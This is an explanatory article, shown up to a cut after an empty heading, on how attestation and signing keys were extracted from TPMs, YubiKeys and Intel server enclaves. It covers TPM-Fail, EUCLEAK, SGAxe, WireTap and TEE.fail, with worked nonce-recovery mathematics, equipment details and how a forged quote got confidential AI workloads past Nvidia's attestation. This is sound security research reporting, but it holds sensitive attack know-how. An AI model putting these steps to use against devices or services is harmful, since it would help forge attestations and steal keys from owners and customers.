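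Of the four kinds of TPM, only the Nuvoton chip took the same time for every ECDSA signature. Later work showed that this was true only of ECDSA and only in some firmware versions. In their 2024 survey, Svenda and colleagues tested the same firmware version, 1.3.2.8, and confirmed that its ECDSA signatures did not leak timing information, but its ECSchnorr and ECDAA signatures and its key generation did. They suspect that Nuvoton used a constant-time multiplication routine for ECDSA and a different one for everything else.

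In a newer Nuvoton version, 7.2.0.1, ECDSA leaked as well. Nuvoton had reported this flaw itself, as CVE-2020-25082 in the public list of known security flaws. Lenovo's *Nuvoton TPM 2.0 ECDSA Vulnerability* (2021) warns that an attacker with physical access could extract the private key, and recommends a firmware update. Svenda and colleagues found the same leak in this version's other elliptic-curve operations, which the public reports had not mentioned.

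The signing time of Infineon's chip varied, but Moghimi and colleagues found no connection between that time and the number of leading zeros or the positions of the ones in the nonce. They could not turn the variation into an attack, and in January 2020 they showed the timings at a cryptography conference as a challenge to others. Their failure did not prove that the chip was safe, and other researchers later recovered keys from Infineon chips by measuring electromagnetic emissions rather than timing.

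### How Intel and ST repaired their TPMs

The researchers reported the flaw to Intel on 1 February 2019. Eleven days later, Intel replied that the fTPM contained an outdated version of Intel's cryptographic library. Some of the same researchers had reported timing leaks in that library in June 2018, and Intel had published the resulting CVE entries by December. The fTPM's behaviour matched those leaks. Intel had corrected the library but evidently had not replaced the older copy in the fTPM's firmware.

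Intel released new firmware on 12 November 2019, more than nine months after the report. Its advisory, *2019.2 IPU* (2019), lists the timing flaw as CVE-2019-11090, one of 24 flaws in the same group of products. Intel rated the flaw's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10, and confirmed that an attacker could exploit it over a network. The company told users to install the latest version from their computer's manufacturer.

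STMicroelectronics (ST) received a report of the flaw in its chips (CVE-2019-16863) on 15 May 2019. It worked with the researchers, who shared their measuring tools, and sent them a corrected version of the TPM. On 12 September they confirmed that their attack no longer worked on it. ST's *Information on ST's TPM firmware update* lists the vulnerable versions with a repaired version for each, and refers owners to their device's manufacturer, such as Lenovo, Dell, Panasonic or HPE.

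Both companies had fixes ready when the attack became public, but owners still depended on computer manufacturers to get them, as they had after ROCA. In *TPM-Fail: What It Means & What to Do About It* (2019), Ari Singer, who had chaired the Trusted Computing Group's working group on TPMs, expected millions of devices to remain unpatched because many owners would never hear about the flaw.

Intel has offered the fTPM since its Haswell processors of 2013, but the advisory lists no fix for firmware older than version 11, which came with a later generation. It is unclear whether the earlier versions leak in the same way. Owners who could not update could switch their software to RSA keys or, for uses other than attestation, generate keys outside the TPM.

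ST also suggested temporary measures for chips that had not received new firmware. In a technical note, STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* (2020), it advises owners to:

- replace each ECDSA key after a fixed number of signatures, before an attacker can collect enough of them
- send the data to the TPM in encrypted form, so that an attacker cannot match messages with signatures and times
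- require a password or other authorisation to use the key
- prevent programs from measuring the TPM's timing precisely

These measures can stop an ordinary user or a remote client, but they offer little protection against an administrator, who can often switch them off. ST warns that they work only if nobody can bypass them undetected. A remote verifier also cannot easily check that they are in place.

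Moghimi and colleagues considered having the operating system delay every TPM reply until a fixed time had passed. This would hide the timing differences from users and remote clients, but the right delay varies between TPMs, and an administrator could remove the delay. They also considered software that detects suspicious series of requests, but an attacker could spread the requests out or mix them with normal ones.

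### Whether owners replaced the exposed keys

As with ROCA, new firmware did not make existing keys safe, because an attacker might already have recovered a key or saved enough timings to recover it later.

STMicroelectronics told owners to delete every ECDSA signing key made with vulnerable firmware and generate a new one after the update. For keys in the part of the TPM reserved for the computer's manufacturer, the company also accepted generating a new key and revoking the old one. Owners had to replace the keys themselves because most of the updates left existing keys in place. Only a move to firmware based on a newer revision of the TPM 2.0 specification required clearing the chip first.

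Microsoft similarly warned owners of ST's chips that, even after installing the firmware, they might have to regenerate keys and enrol again in services that relied on those keys. It knew of no attacks at the time.

The vulnerability database Vulners covers Intel's and ST's TPMs in one entry, which tells owners to install the updates and follow the vendor's advice on regenerating keys. Owners of ST chips could find such advice, but Intel's advisory contains no instructions about existing keys.

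There is no public evidence that any CA revoked certificates because of TPM-Fail. The affected keys would also have been harder for a CA to find than after ROCA, because a key exposed by TPM-Fail has no fingerprint to distinguish it from other keys. The CA would have to know which TPM held the key and which firmware that TPM was running when it signed. If the CA had not recorded this, the only thorough solution would be to replace every elliptic-curve AK from the affected product lines.

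### Recovering Intel keys from nine old signatures

In 2024, failing to replace old Intel keys turned out to be a more serious mistake than it had seemed in 2019. Svenda and colleagues collected at least 1,000 elliptic-curve keys and signatures from each of 45 TPM firmware versions. They also had the private keys, so they could compute every nonce and look for patterns.

In three versions of Intel's fTPM (11.5.0.1058, 11.6.10.1196 and 303.12.0.0), the last 32 bits of every ECDSA and ECSchnorr nonce were 31 zeros followed by a 1. An attacker therefore knows 32 bits of each nonce without measuring anything. All three versions also have the timing leak that TPM-Fail exploits.

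The attacker can use the same lattice as before. A nonce with this ending has the form k = 2^32 x + 1, where x has at most 224 bits. Putting this into the equation k + Ad + B = 0 mod n and dividing by 2^32 gives

x + A′d + B′ = 0 mod n

where A′ = 2^−32 A and B′ = 2^−32 (B + 1), both mod n. The unknown x is now a short number in every equation, and the attacker doesn't have to discard any signatures. Eight signatures provide 8 × 32 = 256 known bits, just enough in theory to determine a 256-bit key. Svenda and colleagues recovered the key from nine. Reviewers for the International Association for Cryptologic Research later reproduced the results of Svenda and colleagues.

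This attack needs far less access than TPM-Fail. The attacker needs only nine saved signatures and the messages they belong to, and does not have to contact the TPM. A verifier that has received nine quotes from the same vulnerable AK can therefore forge another, as can anyone who obtains a copy of the verifier's records.

New firmware cannot protect a key that has already produced nine such signatures. An owner who installed Intel's 2019 update but kept the old key is still exposed, and so is any service that still accepts the key's certificate. Limiting the number of signatures per key, as ST suggested for its own chips, would have helped on these Intel TPMs only if the limit had been extremely low.

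The survey also found two smaller irregularities in ECSchnorr nonces. In Intel version 403.1.0.0, the first byte of the nonce never exceeded 240, out of a possible 255. In Nuvoton version 7.2.2.0, the first bit was always 1. Each irregularity reveals at most one bit per signature, which is too little for a practical attack with published methods and a realistic number of signatures.

Owners may have trouble telling whether their Intel TPM is affected. Some of the leaking fTPMs report versions such as 303.12.0.0 or 401.1.0.0, but Intel's advisory lists fixes by the version of the surrounding firmware, such as 11.8.65 or 12.0.35. An administrator or verifier that reads only the TPM's own version therefore cannot look it up directly in the advisory. Svenda and colleagues found similar problems at several manufacturers, including unclear lists of affected versions and inconsistent fixes.

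## EUCLEAK: recovering signing keys from the electromagnetic emissions of Infineon chips

In 2019, Moghimi and colleagues found no way to exploit the varying signing times of an Infineon TPM. Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab later recovered an ECDSA key from another Infineon chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions as it signed. NinjaLab published the attack in September 2024 and called it EUCLEAK. The flaw is in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its secure chips, and it went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations.

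The attacker needs physical access to the device. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a set of conference slides, describes the steps. The attacker opens the device to reach the chip, holds a small probe over it and records its emissions for a few minutes. The remaining calculation takes between an hour and a day and does not require the device.

### How the chip inverts a nonce

The second half of an ECDSA signature is s = k⁻¹(H(m) + dr) mod n, so the chip has to compute k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce. Infineon's library uses the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides n by k, then k by the remainder, and then each remainder by the next one until the remainder is 0. For each remainder, it also records a number that gives that remainder mod n when multiplied by k. The number recorded for the remainder 1 is the inverse.

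The table shows the divisions for the earlier ECDSA example, with n = 23 and k = 5, and for the same n with k = 8. It also shows how many more binary digits the dividend has than the divisor in each division. In the first division, 23 is 10111 and 5 is 101, so the difference is 2.

| Step | Inverting 5 | Difference in length | Inverting 8 | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 = 4 × 5 + 3 | 2 | 23 = 2 × 8 + 7 | 1 |
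| 2 | 5 = 1 × 3 + 2 | 1 | 8 = 1 × 7 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 = 1 × 2 + 1 | 0 | 7 = 7 × 1 + 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 = 2 × 1 + 0 | 1 | | |

For k = 5, the first line shows that 3 equals −4 × 5 mod 23. It follows that 2 equals 5 × 5 and 1 equals −9 × 5, also mod 23. Since −9 is 14 mod 23, the inverse of 5 is 14, as before.

Inverting 5 takes four divisions and inverting 8 takes three, and the differences in length form the sequences 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 2. An attacker who can read these sequences from a recording can identify 18 of the 22 possible nonces, because no other nonce shares their sequence. The exceptions are 4 and 7, which both give 2, 1, 1, and 16 and 19, which both give 0, 2, 1, 1.

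The library's division method leaks more information. It shifts the divisor left until it is as long as the number being divided, subtracts it, and repeats this with the result. If the result is negative, it adds a shifted divisor instead of subtracting one. To divide 23 by 7, it subtracts 28, which gives −5, and then adds 7, which gives 2. The number of these rounds is also visible in the emissions, and it distinguishes the nonces within each of the two remaining pairs. The last division takes two rounds for the nonce 4 but one for 7, and the second division takes two rounds for 16 but one for 19. Every nonce in the example therefore has its own pattern.

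A real nonce has about 256 bits, and inverting it takes about 150 divisions on average. An attacker who knew the whole-number result of each division could run the algorithm backwards. For k = 5 and n = 23, these results are 4, 1, 1 and 2. The attacker starts from the final remainders, 1 and 0, and computes 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, 1 × 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. The second-to-last result, 5, is the nonce. The emissions don't reveal each division's result exactly, but the attacker can discard any set of guesses that doesn't end in the public number n. Roche found that the leak contains enough information to recover the number being inverted.

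TPM-Fail requires many signatures, but with EUCLEAK one good recording can reveal a complete nonce, which is enough to compute the private key.

### Why masking the nonce did not protect it

To protect the nonce k, Infineon's library multiplies it by a random number u, called a mask, and inverts the product k′ = ku mod n. Multiplying the result by u gives the inverse of k, because u cancels. The attacker therefore learns k′ from the recording and still has to find u to recover k.

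Suppose the chip works modulo 23 and masks the nonce k = 5 by multiplying it by u = 3. It inverts the product, 15, to get 20, then multiplies 20 by 3 to get 60, which reduces to 14, the inverse of 5. The attacker learns only the number 15, which is useless if the mask can be any number from 1 to 22, because every possible nonce would give 15 with some mask.

Infineon's masks are odd numbers of at most 32 bits, much shorter than the nonce. There are about 2.1 billion of them, so a computer can try them all. If the masks in the example could only be 1, 3, 5 or 7, the nonce would have to be 15, 5, 3 or 12. Using the public signature, the attacker can turn these into four candidates for the private key: 20, 7, 9 and 0. The attacker then checks them against the public key and finds that 7 is correct.

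Roche recommends masks as long as the numbers on the curve, or an inversion method that takes the same time for every input. Either change would stop the attack.

### From a practice card to a YubiKey

NinjaLab had already recovered a key from Google's Titan login token in 2021, which contained an older chip made by NXP. For the new project, the laboratory chose Infineon's SLE 78, the most common secure element in login tokens that follow FIDO, a widely used standard for signing in to websites. Yubico's YubiKey 5 contains this chip.

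A YubiKey doesn't let outsiders run their own code, so NinjaLab first studied the Feitian A22, a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), the slides of an earlier talk, describes how the team loaded its own program onto the card to create and check signatures. Checking a signature involves inverting s, which is public, so Roche could calculate what the algorithm should do and compare this with the recording. The number of steps matched, and steps in which the two numbers differed in length by more than five bits were visibly longer.

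When the card signed, however, the number of steps did not match the nonce. Roche suspected a mask and assumed it was short enough to guess, because otherwise there was no point in continuing. For each possible mask, the team calculated the sequence of length differences it would produce and compared that sequence with the recording. The masks that matched were always odd 32-bit numbers.

The length differences alone were not enough for a working attack, and a first attempt failed. The team succeeded after fully reconstructing the unusual division routine, including the rounds in which the library adds the divisor back. It then knew what each small variation in timing meant.

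In the final test, the team attacked a YubiKey 5Ci whose private key they did not know. They recorded 200 signatures and kept the six recordings that were easiest to read, in which the length differences stayed at five bits or less for the first half of the inversion. The attack worked on five of the six. At that rate, an attacker can expect one usable recording in every 40 signatures and needs only one. Roche thinks more preparation could make the selection unnecessary. The team still did part of the reading by hand.

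### What NinjaLab showed on Infineon's TPM

NinjaLab also measured two newer Infineon products on evaluation boards, an Optiga TPM and the Optiga Trust M, a security chip for connected devices. The recordings in Roche's slides show both chips inverting s while they check a signature, with the same kind of timing pattern as the Feitian card. In the slides, Roche does not report recovering a private key from either chip.

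This is good evidence that the TPM uses the leaking algorithm, but weaker evidence of how much work a full attack on it would take. NinjaLab nevertheless lists all existing versions of Infineon's TPMs as affected. Infineon later produced new TPM firmware to correct the flaw, which supports that view.

The need for physical access protects attestation less than it protects login, because the attacker may be the machine's owner. If the AK uses ECDSA, the owner can request as many quotes as the attack requires and record the chip's emissions while it signs them.

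### NCC Group's attempt to repeat the attack

NinjaLab describes the equipment as expensive, but a later project at the security consultancy NCC Group suggests that some of it need not be. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the consultancy's two-week attempt in late 2024 to repeat the attack, on which NinjaLab had spent about two years.

NinjaLab had used a commercial probe half a millimetre wide. With no time to get one, Kondziela bent the inner wire of a thin cable around a drill bit to make a loop of the same size. The shielding tube came from a discarded heating and cooling sensor. Three amplifiers in series raised the signal's voltage about a thousandfold. An adjustable stage of a kind sold on Amazon held the target under a microscope.

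The target was a small USB-C security key, which signs only after someone touches it. Kondziela soldered a switch to the touch sensor so that a computer could simulate the touch, but the switch's delay varied slightly, so many recordings missed the right moment. The team later found a factory-test input that would have triggered the touch circuit directly.

The recordings showed the same stages of signing as NinjaLab's, and the team could make out the details that leak the key. Time ran out before the team could recover a private key, which still required a slightly better signal and extensive processing. Kondziela's summary on the company's website, dated 27 October 2025, calls this a successful replication of the attack, which goes further than the report. The project confirms that a skilled engineer can capture the signal with a home-made probe, but not that the key can then be recovered.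 Kondziela expects the same equipment to work on other chips, probably more easily, because Infineon's are among the hardest targets.

### The attestation key in a login token

A FIDO token creates a new key pair for each account. When a user registers the token with a website or an employer, it can sign a statement about the new key with a separate attestation key, which the manufacturer has certified. The statement shows which model of token holds the new key, and some organisations use it to accept only models they have approved.

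If every token had its own attestation key, websites could use the key to recognise the same person across different accounts. TPMs avoid this by using separate AKs. Makers of login tokens can avoid it by giving a whole batch of devices the same attestation key, so that a statement identifies only the batch.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) acknowledges that an attacker could extract this attestation key and use it to create a fraudulent YubiKey. The fake could be a program on an ordinary computer that generates a login key, signs a false statement that the key is in a YubiKey, and passes an employer's check for approved models. The attacker could not use the attestation key to sign in to other people's accounts, because each account has its own key. But the employer could no longer be sure that its employees' login keys were in hardware.

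An attacker can do this without stealing anything, by buying an affected token, opening it and registering it repeatedly, since it signs with the attestation key each time. If other tokens share that key, the manufacturer or the employer can keep out the fakes only by rejecting the key, which also shuts out every genuine token in the batch.

Yubico suggests that organisations that depend on this check add a second proof, such as one-time passwords from the token or a different kind of attestation. YubiKeys have two other attestation keys, one for PIV (a US government standard for smartcard login) and one for OpenPGP. Both are RSA keys by default, so EUCLEAK does not affect them. If an owner has replaced one with an elliptic-curve key, an attacker with the token could extract that key without knowing the PIN.

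For signing keys, Yubico now recommends RSA or Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme that does not invert a secret nonce. This reverses the advice after ROCA, when owners of Infineon devices had good reason to move from RSA to elliptic curves.

### Yubico's rating and NinjaLab's assessment

Yubico rated the flaw as moderate, with a score of 4.9 out of 10. An attacker needs the token, specialised equipment and knowledge of the victim's accounts. The attacker may also need the token's PIN or the identifier of the login key to make the token sign. A website reveals that identifier during login, sometimes after the username alone and sometimes only after the victim's password. Yubico adds that owners who notice that a token is missing can remove it from their accounts, but this helps less if the attacker returns the token before its owner notices.

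The token maker Swissbit gave the same score in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01*, which covers the iShield Key 1 with firmware older than 3.35.0. An independent commentary, *Yubikey Key Vulnerability* (2024), likewise tells most YubiKey users not to worry, including software developers who believe intelligence agencies are targeting them.

NinjaLab agrees with Yubico about ordinary users and considers it safer for them to sign in with an affected token than without one. Tokens mainly protect against phishing, in which criminals trick people into entering their passwords on fake websites. But in NinjaLab's view, every security chip that runs Infineon's library is vulnerable. Electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars also use such chips, though NinjaLab had not tested any of those products.

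heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the BSI examined German identity cards, passports and residence permits and found that the attack does not work on them. Some of these documents contain Infineon chips, but none use them with Infineon's library.

Yubico's rating is reasonable for a stolen token, but less so for the attestation key, which an attacker can extract from a token they own. The attacker then knows the PIN, has no victim to deceive and can take as long as necessary. The attack still requires equipment and expertise, but the attacker may need them only once for a whole batch.

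### Tokens that could not be updated

NinjaLab told Yubico about the flaw on 19 April 2024. On 21 May, Yubico began shipping YubiKeys with firmware 5.7, which replaces Infineon's cryptographic library with Yubico's own. Work on the library probably began before NinjaLab's report, since a month is very little time to write and test one, and Yubico describes the change as part of ongoing work to depend less on suppliers. An update for the YubiHSM 2, a device that stores keys for servers, followed on 2 September, the day before the advisory appeared.

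The new firmware did not help people who already had a YubiKey, because Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its tokens. heise online explains that settings burned into the chip prevent them. Yubico argues that an update mechanism could itself introduce vulnerabilities. Blocking updates protects tokens from malicious firmware, but it also means that owners of a flawed token can only fix the problem by replacing it.

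Yubico did not start a replacement programme, citing the moderate rating as one reason. It told heise online that it would consider requests case by case, but early customer reports indicated that it was turning individuals down. Customers who needed tokens certified under FIPS, a US government standard, had a further difficulty because the new version was still being certified when Yubico published the advisory.

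Owners who keep an affected token can require a PIN or a fingerprint for each login. Roche also recommends that websites check FIDO's signature counter, which increases each time the token signs. If a copy and the original are both in use, their counters will differ, and the website can detect the mismatch. Yubico advises organisations to ask for the token more often, so that employees discover sooner that one is missing. These measures protect accounts but do not stop someone from extracting the attestation key of their own token.

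### Infineon's patched library

Infineon had a corrected library by the time NinjaLab published the attack, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The BSI soon issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated firmware, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Secorvo, a German security consultancy, dates them to October 2024. Roche lists the new TPM versions as 15.24, 16.24, 17.24, 26.24 and 27.24. The older SLB 9665 and SLB 9670 with firmware versions 5 to 7, which Infineon had already had to fix after ROCA, are not on the list.

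Roche's list of library versions also includes no corrected version for the oldest affected chip family, which used the same library version as the Feitian card. The three newer families have corrected versions, but these reach a finished product only if its maker adopts them and can still update the devices it has sold. The BSI told heise online that some products could receive updates and that others might require their operators to manage the risk. It also said that manufacturers would inform their customers where necessary, since the certified chips pass through complex supply chains and rarely go straight to consumers.

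Secorvo noted in November 2024 that most manufacturers that might be affected had not said whether their products were vulnerable. Infineon had made no public statement by March 2025, according to Roche. Feitian was in a better position because the Infineon-based products it was then selling used Feitian's own library.

NinjaLab requested an entry in the public list of known flaws, but MITRE, which manages the list, rejected the request and used CVE-2024-45678 instead. The description, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), lists the YubiKey 5 and the YubiHSM 2, with a note that other uses of an Infineon library may be affected. It does not include the name of any TPM, so an administrator who searches for one by name will not find the entry.

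A chip's certificate does not show whether the chip is vulnerable either. The sec-certs project, which collects such documents, includes a BSI certificate, valid until September 2029, for a group of Infineon chips. It covers library version 3.35.001, which Roche lists as corrected, and versions 3.02.000 and 3.33.003, listed as vulnerable. Buyers have to ask the product's maker which version its chip uses.

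## Attestation keys extracted from Intel and AMD server processors

A TPM or login token keeps its keys in a small, separate chip. Server processors also sign attestations, but the programs that hold the signing keys use the server's ordinary memory. Researchers have extracted Intel's attestation keys several times since 2018, first with software alone and in 2025 by observing traffic between the processor and memory.

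Attestation keys in Intel and AMD server processors belong to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to them. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE allows one company to run a chip, another to secure it, and a customer to control the data. A customer can rent a server and process confidential records on it without letting the cloud provider see them.

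Intel sells two kinds of TEE. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a program, or part of one, in an isolated area called an enclave. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a server with others. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

### How a server processor attests

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data centre operators, describes attestation with TDX. It takes four steps:

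1. The protected virtual machine requests a report from the processor. The report contains measurements of the virtual machine and a short piece of data that the virtual machine supplies, such as a fresh number from the verifier.
2. The virtual machine passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a program that Intel wrote and signed. It runs in an SGX enclave on the same server.
3. The Quoting Enclave checks that the report comes from this server and signs it with the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.
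4. The verifier checks the signature, the measurements and the version of every component that the protection depends on.

A second Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies the attestation key by signing it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel certifies the PCK after the operator registers the server. An attacker who steals the attestation key can forge quotes. With the PCK, the attacker can also certify new attestation keys, which both SGX and TDX accept.

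The PCK identifies one server, much as an EK identifies one TPM. But both Intel enclaves keep their working data in the server's memory modules, where anyone who opens the case can reach it. The processor encrypts this data before writing it to memory and decrypts it after reading it back. An attacker can therefore try to read the decrypted copy inside the processor or learn something from the encrypted copy in memory.

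### Foreshadow and SGAxe

The early attacks read the decrypted copy by exploiting the way processors use data before they finish checking whether a program may see it. The processor later discards the result, but traces remain in its internal storage.

Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, could read any data in the processor's cache, the fast memory closest to its cores. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, this included the contents of enclaves and Intel's attestation keys. Intel's fixes for the affected processors date from the second quarter of 2018.

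In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin extracted an attestation key from a desktop computer that had all of Intel's updates and that Intel's own service rated as trusted. The operating system stored the attestation key encrypted on disk, so they paused Intel's Quoting Enclave while the decryption key was in memory and read the decryption key from there. On average they got only 84% of the bytes right, but the encryption method expands its key into a longer series by fixed rules, so they could use the rest of the series to correct the errors, which took seconds on a laptop. Careful programming of the enclave could not have prevented this, because the enclave was not running while they read its memory.

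Both attacks extracted keys for Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the attestation scheme that Intel used before it introduced the PCK. An EPID signature shows that one processor in a group of millions signed, without showing which one. In this anonymous mode, a single stolen key therefore cast doubt on the whole group. Intel recommended a default mode that let a verifier link signatures to one machine.

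### TCB recovery step by step

Intel's answer to such thefts is TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of all the components that have to work correctly for the TEE to be secure, including the microcode, which is the processor's own internal program. Each component has a security version number, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Intel corrects the faulty component and raises its security version number.
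2. The computer's manufacturer usually has to include the correction in a BIOS update, an update to the software that starts the machine. The owner installs it and restarts the computer. Some newer components, such as the TDX module, can be updated while the server is running.
3. The processor derives keys for the new version from a secret built into it. The old version cannot derive them.
4. If the update changed the BIOS, the operator registers the server with Intel again. The operator then obtains a new PCK certificate.
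5. Intel signs and publishes new reference data that lists the versions it considers secure.
6. Verifiers download this data, after which quotes made with an old version count as out of date.

On EPID machines, the processor instead obtained a new attestation key from Intel's server after the update. In both schemes, Intel doesn't have to find out which keys attackers have stolen, because every key from the old version becomes out of date at once. The TPMs in use at the time of ROCA and TPM-Fail had no equivalent mechanism.

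Protection depends on how soon owners install the update and verifiers apply the new data. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked BIOS updates from six motherboard manufacturers for six serious SGX flaws. The manufacturers took about 52 days after publication to cover half of their products, and owners still had to install the update by hand.

If Intel declared the old version out of date on the day it published a flaw, many honest machines would fail attestation. Intel therefore allows a grace period, which has grown much longer:

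- In August 2023, Intel (2023) supplied the new reference data by default about six to eight weeks after it published a flaw.
- Intel later extended this delay to 12 months, as Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on the company's support forum, explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

A verifier can get the new data on the day of publication only if it explicitly requests it. According to the dates in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the corrections to TDX published on 10 February 2026 become part of the default data on 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier with default settings therefore still treats a server without those corrections as up to date.

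Intel also postponed enforcement of its 2022 corrections after problems with an update appeared on some products. It had planned to require the corrections in production from 19 July 2022, but set a new goal of no later than 18 April 2023.

PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, used SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. Van Schaik and colleagues found that it was an even more lenient verifier, accepting machines that Intel's service had reported as out of date. They could therefore use Foreshadow, a flaw whose fix had long been published, to obtain attestation keys that PowerDVD still trusted. They also extracted disc decryption keys from its enclaves.

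The same survey describes a 2022 attack on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' transactions confidential by processing them in SGX enclaves, which all share one secret value. Intel had published flaws in its processors but had not yet started the recovery that would enforce the corrections through attestation. The researchers registered a vulnerable server as a member of the network and extracted the shared value. They could have used it to decrypt all the confidential data on the network, but tested this only on their own transactions.

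### What encrypted memory reveals

Since the attacks of 2025 observe the encrypted copy, it matters how the processor encrypts it. SGX on personal computers used a method with additional protection against tampering and replay, but it could cover only 512 MB of memory. For servers, Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB. It moved to AES-XTS, a faster and simpler method whose result depends on only three things:

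ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The memory encryption key stays the same while the server runs. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the memory bus both times. Someone observing the bus can't decrypt the data but can see when a value is written to the same address again.

This is harmless for data that rarely repeats, such as a long text, but dangerous if the address can hold only a few possible values. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who has seen the ciphertext for each answer can recognise every later answer without the encryption key.

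ECDSA signing creates this situation because many programs process the nonce k in groups of bits, as Intel's fTPM does, and fetch a multiple of P from a table for each group. An observer who has learned which ciphertext belongs to which table entry can read the nonce group by group.

In the earlier example, the nonce k was 5, which is 0101 in binary. With groups of two bits, the program fetches the entry for 01, quadruples it to get 4P, and adds the entry for 01 again to get 5P. The observer recognises the same entry both times and computes 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. Combining this nonce with the signature, using the algebra shown before, gives the private key, 7. For a real key the table is larger, but one fully observed signature is still enough.

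Constant-time code fixes TPM-Fail but doesn't help here, because different nonces still put different values in memory, and those values have different ciphertexts.

### WireTap

Two groups published attacks on server memory encryption in the autumn of 2025. Both used an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses so that the attacker could read and change protected data. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the memory traffic.

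WireTap, made public on 30 September 2025, attacks SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* identifies the stolen key as the ECDSA signing key of Intel's Quoting Enclave, which is the attestation key itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took less than 45 minutes with hardware costing under $1,000, and that Intel's verification software accepted the forged quotes.

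The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the shared secret value, which others had extracted from an enclave in 2022.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, published on 28 October 2025, extended the attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Most of its team had worked on WireTap. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected (*TEE.fail*, 2025).

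Earlier research put the cost of equipment for observing server memory at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call this a vast overestimate. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and consider the attack feasible for a hobbyist. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which an operator who owns the server can do.

The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave on a fifth-generation Xeon, using a single signing operation. The server had every update, and its status in Intel's reference data was "UpToDate", the best available. With the PCK, the researchers certified their own attestation keys and signed quotes for software that ran without any protection. The forged quotes can come from any computer, because signing no longer depends on the server the key came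 from.

The results for AMD were narrower. On a server with Zen 5 processors, the team recovered an ECDSA signing key from OpenSSL, an ordinary cryptographic program running in a protected virtual machine. AMD had recently added ciphertext hiding, which stops the software that manages virtual machines from reading their encrypted memory. This does not affect an interposer, which reads the memory connection directly. The attack broke the virtual machine's confidentiality, but the key belonged to the program and could not be used to sign AMD attestations.

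The secret attestation keys came from Intel's TEEs, not AMD's, but news reports made this easy to misread. The Hacker News (2025) quoted a statement by the researchers about keys from both companies' TEEs, "including in some cases secret attestation keys".

The attacks on the two companies' processors obtained the following keys:

| Attack | Key extracted | What the attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
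| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel EPID attestation key | Forge SGX quotes |
| SGAxe (2020) | Intel EPID attestation key, from a fully updated machine | Forge SGX quotes |
| WireTap (2025) | Attestation key of Intel's Quoting Enclave | Forge SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail (2025), Intel | PCK, from a fully updated server | Certify new attestation keys and forge SGX and TDX quotes |
| TEE.fail (2025), AMD | OpenSSL signing key in a virtual machine | Sign as that program, but not forge AMD attestations |

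### How GPU work passed Nvidia's attestation

The researchers did not extract a key from any Nvidia chip. Nvidia's Confidential Computing protects data on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work, and lets a GPU sign its own attestation. A customer who wants to run an AI model privately needs protection on both the GPU and the server's processor, since the data passes through the processor on its way to the GPU. The customer therefore checks an attestation from each.

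Chuang and colleagues tested this with dstack, Phala Network's tools for running applications under TDX. They forged the processor's quote with the stolen PCK and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, accepted the combination. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

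The GPU's attestation was authentic, but it proved only that a genuine Nvidia GPU in the right state existed somewhere, not that this GPU was doing the customer's work. The customer relied on the software in the protected virtual machine to ensure that, and the processor's quote was the only evidence about that software. Once the attacker could forge the quote, the GPU's attestation gave the customer no protection, even though the GPU's own key was uncompromised.

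### Other systems that the researchers broke

BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to stop its operators from misusing the transactions they put in order. It handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month. With a forged attestation, an operator could extract secret settings, see other people's trades and profit by trading ahead of them without being detected.

For Secret, the team observed the network's own enclave on one server, recovered that server's private key for the network, and used it to obtain the master key that all the servers share. The team deliberately did not use the stolen PCK, so the experiment shows that better protection for Intel's two attestation enclaves would not be a sufficient repair. Every other program that handles a key in protected memory would need protection against the same observer.

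### Whether physical attacks count

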